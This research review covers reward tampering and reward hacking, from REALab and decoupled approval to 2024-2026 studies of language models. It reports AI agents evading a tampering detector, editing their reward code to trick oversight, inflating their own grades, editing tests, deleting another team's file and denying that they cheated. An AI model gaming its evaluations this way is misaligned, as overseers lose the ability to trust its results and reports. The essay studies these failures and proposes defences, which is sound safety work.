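None of these tests let an agent corrupt its own reward. In most simulated environments agents can't, because the reward arrives through a channel they can't affect. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D platform without this protection. Feedback reaches the agent through registers, which are physical objects in the same world as the agent. The main type is a pair of blocks that stores a number as the distance between them along one axis. An agent that pushes or carries a block changes the number. Moving one block corrupts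 only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading too.

In this setup, tampering changes the stored output of a reward function but not the function itself. Kumar and colleagues argue that changing the output at every step is equivalent to changing the function if the agent observes the same feedback either way. This holds for an agent that learns only from the numbers it receives, but not for a current-RF agent, which scores predicted futures with the function itself. REALab's registers each hold a single number, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that current-RF optimization requires communicating far more than that. The platform's first experiments therefore tested other remedies.

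### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used REALab to test one of these. The agents learn from approval, a supervisor's rating of how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. Since the rating already covers those consequences, the agent only has to choose the action with the highest expected rating now. This is called myopic optimization, and it removes the incentive to set up opportunities for tampering later.

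A myopic agent can still gain by tampering immediately, because an action that corrupts the feedback gets credit for the corrupted rating. Decoupled approval breaks this link by having the agent draw two actions independently from the same policy at each step. The agent executes one and asks for a rating of the other, and it learns only about the action it asked about.

An example in the paper's appendix has two actions, which can be labelled "work" and "tamper". The true ratings are 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but executing "tamper" adds 10 to any rating the agent receives. An agent rated on the actions it executes gets 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. With decoupling, working and tampering are rated 1 and 0 when the agent works, and 11 and 10 when it tampers, so working is rated 1 higher in both cases.

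The same cancellation occurs in the policy gradient version, which makes an action more likely in proportion to its rating. Let k be the action the agent asks about, δ(k) its true rating, c the amount that tampering adds, and ∇log π(k) the direction that makes k more likely. The expected update is

E[(δ(k) + c) · ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) · ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)].

The last term factors into a product because c depends on the executed action, which is independent of k. The second factor is always zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1. This leaves the update the agent would have received without tampering.

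The main experiment used a task called Unlock Door. Small apples worth 1 point each lie in a large room, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Picking up the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback was ever off by more than 10. They measured return by the true reward, regardless of what feedback the agent had learned from.

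| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Agent with secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure reward had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is roughly how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The decoupled policy gradient agent matched that rate. Most of the improvement over standard RL came with approval and myopic optimization, before any decoupling. The approval agents without decoupling mostly gathered apples and tampered only when a block lay in their path. For the policy gradient agents, decoupling then reduced tampering from 18% to 6%, a larger change than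 the variation between runs, which was up to 3%. Their return rose by only 0.3, which is within the variation between runs.

The tampering detector showed that an agent can learn to evade a direct penalty for tampering. The detector was a neural network that subtracted reward when it detected tampering and ended the episode when its confidence was fairly high. It caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent that had not trained against it. An agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without triggering it in 46% of episodes.

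These results should be read with caution. Most figures average only two training runs, and agents from the three standard RL runs differed by 20% in how often they tampered. The approval came from a network that Uesato and colleagues had already trained on the same task with secure reward, so the experiment does not show whether people could supply ratings of that quality, especially for actions the agent never carries out. On a second task, approval agents almost never tampered, whether or not the approval was decoupled, but the simulated supervisor for that task had learned to penalize tampering.

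The theoretical guarantee also assumes that tampering raises the ratings of all actions equally. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which specifically raise their own ratings. For instance, a personal assistant that flatters its user might make the user rate flattery more highly, which would change the difference between the ratings of flattery and other actions.

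### Does the algorithm optimize what the analysis assumes?

Uesato and colleagues object that most earlier work on tampering, including the analysis with causal influence diagrams, starts from an agent with a known objective, when an algorithm's real objective can't be inferred from its stated one. Their own Q-learning agent, for example, needs a correction that makes larger updates for actions it rarely asks about. They ran the algorithm on the "work" and "tamper" example 100 times with the correction and 100 times without it, using the same function to produce the ratings. The agent preferred "work" on more than 80% of steps in 98% of the runs with the correction, but in only 15% of the runs without it.

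This happens because the agent's policy changes during training. When the policy leans towards tampering, the agent both tampers and asks about tampering more often. Its ratings of tampering therefore come disproportionately from periods when all ratings are inflated, even though the action it takes and the action it asks about are independent at any given step.

Uesato and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of analysis complement each other. Researchers can reason about objectives to find designs, and study the algorithm to check whether its behaviour fits the assumptions. This seems right, but it means that the claims about current-RF and uninfluenceable agents apply only to a system that actually optimizes the stated sum, and someone has to check this for each algorithm.

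*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an idealized agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. If its designers send a large reward to signal that they like something about the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this. In REALab, for example, the hypotheses "collect apples" and "increase the number stored in the blocks" predict the same rewards until a block moves out of place. Once the agent moves a block, only the second hypothesis fits the rewards it receives. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter argue that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

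The argument depends on a few assumptions, and Cohen asks in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* whether researchers can design agents that avoid them. Current-RF optimization is a candidate because an agent that can query its reward function does not have to guess from past rewards what the function rewards. However, if the function is a model trained on human feedback, it may have learned to score signs of approval instead of the things people approve of. A direct learner can use its likelihood to rule out the unwanted hypothesis, if the designer specifies that likelihood correctly. The possible remedies Cohen and colleagues discuss include myopia and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behaviour, but they have concerns about both.

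The conclusion also does not extend to every advanced system. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced systems trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. Whether systems trained on reward end up pursuing it is also disputed, and Cohen discusses this question in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A system that learned useful habits from its rewards without representing reward as a goal would have no reason to care which hypothesis about the reward is true.

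## Evidence from language models (2024 to 2026)

Language models now do much of their work in computer environments that can contain the software that scores them. Researchers can therefore observe whether trained models tamper when they can, and begin to test whether they do so because they pursue reward. Most studies use the term "reward hacking", which covers both reward gaming and tampering. Whether a case meets the 2021 definition depends on what the model could alter.

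### Editing the reward code

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, gave OpenAI models a chance to edit the code that computed their reward. This was the last of five tasks, adapted from Denison and colleagues, that call for increasingly serious deception. The first rewards flattery of the user's philosophical views. In two later ones, the model can falsify a checklist to make its work look finished. This is input tampering, because the grader stays the same and receives false information. Only the last task, in which the model can rewrite the reward function, clearly meets the 2021 definition.

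After each attempt, the model saw its reward. If the reward was low, the model had to reflect on how to improve and try again, while still able to see its earlier attempts. On the harder checklist task, gpt-4o-mini never cheated in 10,000 single attempts but cheated in 2% of sequences with reflection. Among the stronger models, the rate reached 97%. Reflection alone never led gpt-4o or gpt-4o-mini to edit the reward code.

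McKee-Reid and colleagues then fine-tuned gpt-4o-mini on its successful attempts at the first four tasks, one task after another, and tested it on the fifth without reflection. When the training examples came from sequences with reflection, the model edited its reward function in two of three runs, though very rarely. In one transcript, it reasoned that the change would "trick the oversight into giving me a higher score". When the examples came from ordinary single attempts, it never did so.

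Two of the three runs with ordinary sampling stopped early for lack of successful attempts to train on and never reached the reward code, which weakens the comparison. All five tasks also require cheating for a high reward, so every training example involved cheating. McKee-Reid and colleagues note that examples of cheating would probably make up only a small part of the data in more realistic training.

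### A model that grades itself

A model may also control its reward without changing any code. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions. In the first, the model answered a question and then graded its answer from 0 to 1, and this grade was its reward. In the other two, the reward came from an external measure of accuracy. The model still graded itself in the second condition but not in the third.

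The first condition favours inflated grades, as a short proof shows. Suppose honest work earns at most r per step on average, where r is less than 1. A model that gives itself full marks earns 1 now. It can give itself full marks at every later step whatever it does now, so later rewards are the same under both options. Giving itself full marks now therefore earns at least 1 − r more on average than honest work, for any discount factor.

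Llama-3.1-8B behaved as predicted when summarizing news articles. When the grade it gave itself was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 under external scoring. The average grade exceeded average accuracy by about 0.92. This gap was still about 0.55 when the grade didn't affect the reward, so using the grade as the reward accounted for roughly 0.37 of the inflation.

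The remaining inflation may partly reflect how accuracy was measured. Africa and Ting scored summaries by how far their wording overlapped with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score low. On arithmetic and on classifying film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation was near zero or negative once the grade no longer set the reward. A model can also learn the task while cheating. Mistral-7B still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

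Whether this counts as reward function tampering depends on what the reward function includes. If it is only the rule that sets the reward to whatever grade the model reports, the rule never changed and the model gave it false information. If it also includes the grader, the model is part of its own reward function, and training changed how that part worked. In both cases, the designers' assumption that the model would grade honestly failed. The model didn't need to plan any of this, because training reinforces whichever grades produce more reward.

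### Tests and self-improving software

Coding agents are often scored by tests in the same folder as their work. In *EvilGenie* (2025), Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld built an environment where agents could edit the test files or hard-code the expected answers into their programs. When the tests determine the reward, editing them is reward function tampering, while hard-coding the answers is reward gaming. Gabor and colleagues found that another language model recognized clear cases of cheating very well, and that adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

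Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also mixes the two problems. Its agents can skip verification steps, infer answers from nearby data or tamper with functions used in the evaluation. Across 13 models, the share of attempts with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek-R1 model. These rates do not separate tampering with the evaluation from the other exploits.

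Edits to scoring software matter more when they carry over to later rounds. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examines systems that repeatedly rewrite their own harness, the software that runs a language model, gives it tools and records its results. One such system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but relies on test results instead of proofs, so a rewrite that corrupts those results can look useful.

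To find a reliable auditor, Wang and colleagues first had a language model plant pairs of edits in real harness changes. Each pair had one harmful and one harmless edit, at the same location and with the same apparent purpose. The best auditor, Claude Opus 5, classified 90.4% of the samples correctly. For the real runs, they chose a much cheaper model, GPT 5.6 Luna, which located 74.9% of the planted harmful edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones.

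They then applied Luna to published runs of five systems. One system, ScientistOne, does not evolve its own harness, but its agents can change their workspace and shared settings.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings still present in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Could not be traced |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
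| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

In HyperAgents and DGM, the best-scoring agent after 80 to 100 iterations still contained some edits from the first ten.

The category is much broader than reward function tampering. Wang and colleagues count any change that breaks one of seven obligations, such as keeping complete records or staying within authorized access, whether or not the change raised a score. They also ignore the model's intent, so an ordinary bug can count. In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation code, where reward function tampering would mostly appear. In ADAS, the largest group concerned how the agent runs. One example that does look like tampering is two lines of code that replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 before the system saves it.

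The exact rates are also uncertain. If an iteration contained ten harmless edits and Luna independently flagged each with a probability of 6.3%, it would report at least one false finding 48% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because Wang and colleagues designed the planted harmless edits to resemble harmful ones. But larger changes create more opportunities for false findings, which could explain part of the difference between systems. If the findings are genuine, the persistence of early edits is stronger evidence of a problem, because one bad change can distort the selection of every later agent.

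### How often current models cheat

By December 2026, the newest models from some developers rarely cheated in standard tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates were 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for its GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. The seven lowest rates were all for OpenAI and Anthropic models.

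Gray Swan's measure also covers more than tampering. Faisal lists three kinds of cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space deleted a large file that another team was using, which is harmful but does not change the reward function. Tampering is only part of the total, so GPT-6.2 Astra tampered in at most 0.8% of runs, while the 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash could include a lot of tampering or very little.

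Low rates in one set of tests may not carry over to another. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark with ten categories of tasks, notes that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that the benchmark's designers planted. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

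Agents can also start cheating because a teammate does. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models, which could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, most cheated after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% did when the record showed that the cheat had succeeded. Even after an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

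The effect carried over to new problems. When agents started a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. Vaid's agents cheated to pass an automated check, which can be done without changing the check. But the results make it risky to predict how a group of agents will behave by testing them one at a time.

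### Do trained models pursue reward?

The causal analysis assumes an agent that optimizes a stated objective, and addresses whether that objective is safe, which researchers call outer alignment. Inner alignment is the separate question of whether training produces an agent that pursues the objective. If trained models don't pursue reward, they may never be motivated to tamper, even when the causal diagram shows an incentive to do so.

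Alex Turner made the best-known version of this objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites him for the point that a model can reliably earn high reward without reasoning about reward or having any internal concept of it. For example, a model that had only learned the habits of a good summarizer would have no reason to look for the grading code.

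High scores can't distinguish a model that tries to satisfy its grader from one that tries to do what its developers want, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader and measured how much the models' behaviour changed to match. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on these beliefs.

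Researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of made-up documents. One set implied that the grader rewards completing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They did not put this information in the prompt because a model might disbelieve it or recognize that it was being tested. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

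The models were checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

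Tests of coding style gave similar results. Across 14 evaluations, later checkpoints increasingly adopted the style they believed the grader preferred over the one they believed users or developers did. When the documents described conflicting preferences between two other parties, such as users and developers, the size of the effect changed little during training. This suggests that the models became more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just to instructions in general. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training that taught it to cheat on tests increased the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

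This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model seek what its grader rewards. It is compatible with Turner's point that reward need not become a model's goal, but it counts against assuming that it won't. It is less clear how far this applies to released models, since the o3 checkpoints had no safety training. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary with the setting. A model might reason about graders on coding tasks and rely on ordinary habits in conversation.

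The promise experiment gave the models no way to change the grader, so it can't distinguish a model that optimizes for the largest possible score from one that optimizes to satisfy the current grader. Both would break the promise when they believed the grader rewarded it. The first would gain from rewriting the grader, but the second would not, for the same reason that a current-RF agent would not. To tell them apart, an experiment would have to let the model edit the grader and vary whether the model believes the edited version will determine its score.

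However, a model can tamper without seeking reward. A model that has often earned reward by editing checklists may edit other files out of habit, which could be what happened in the gpt-4o-mini experiment. The dispute matters most for situations unlike training, where a habit should be less likely to appear but a model that seeks reward could still work out new ways to get it.

### Scoring with an untouched copy

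Current-RF optimization suggests a simple change to how developers train language models, although this is an inference from the 2021 theory rather than an experimental result.

Suppose an honest attempt at a coding task passes the tests 30% of the time, but a model can instead edit the test file so that any program passes. If the edited file determines the reward, editing gets a reward of 1 and honest attempts average 0.3. If the trainers score the result with a copy of the tests saved before the attempt, editing the test file without doing the task gets a reward of 0, because the program still fails the saved tests. In the earlier notation, the final reward is then R(Sₘ; Θₖ) instead of R(Sₘ; Θₘ).

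A model that does the work and also edits the file still earns 0.3 on average. Training then neither rewards nor discourages the edit, so a habit of editing acquired elsewhere could survive. This resembles the indifference of a TI-ignoring agent.

The protection is weaker than in the theory because a saved copy is a file that still exists while the model works. If the model can access that file, or the program that runs it, its actions can again affect the reward through the reward function. Only security measures prevent this, and Everitt, Hutter and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on them.

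Another difference is that the agent in the theory uses the present reward function to compare plans, whereas here the trainers use it to score finished work. The model may still learn some other goal. A reward-seeking model that wrongly believed the working file determined its score might edit the file, even though training had never rewarded this.

If an untouched copy of the tests runs in an environment the model controls, the model might still falsify the results, so trainers should move the finished program to a clean environment before testing it. The copy also keeps any flaws in the original tests, so hard-coded answers that pass the original will pass the copy too.

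Self-improving agents need a stricter safeguard than scoring each round with a copy of the evaluation code saved at the start of that round. An edit made in round 3 cannot raise the score in round 3, but if the edited code survives, it becomes the saved copy for round 4 and distorts every comparison from then on. To prevent this, developers could keep the evaluation code from the first round outside the agent's reach and require a person to approve any replacement. Real improvements to the evaluation would also have to wait for approval.
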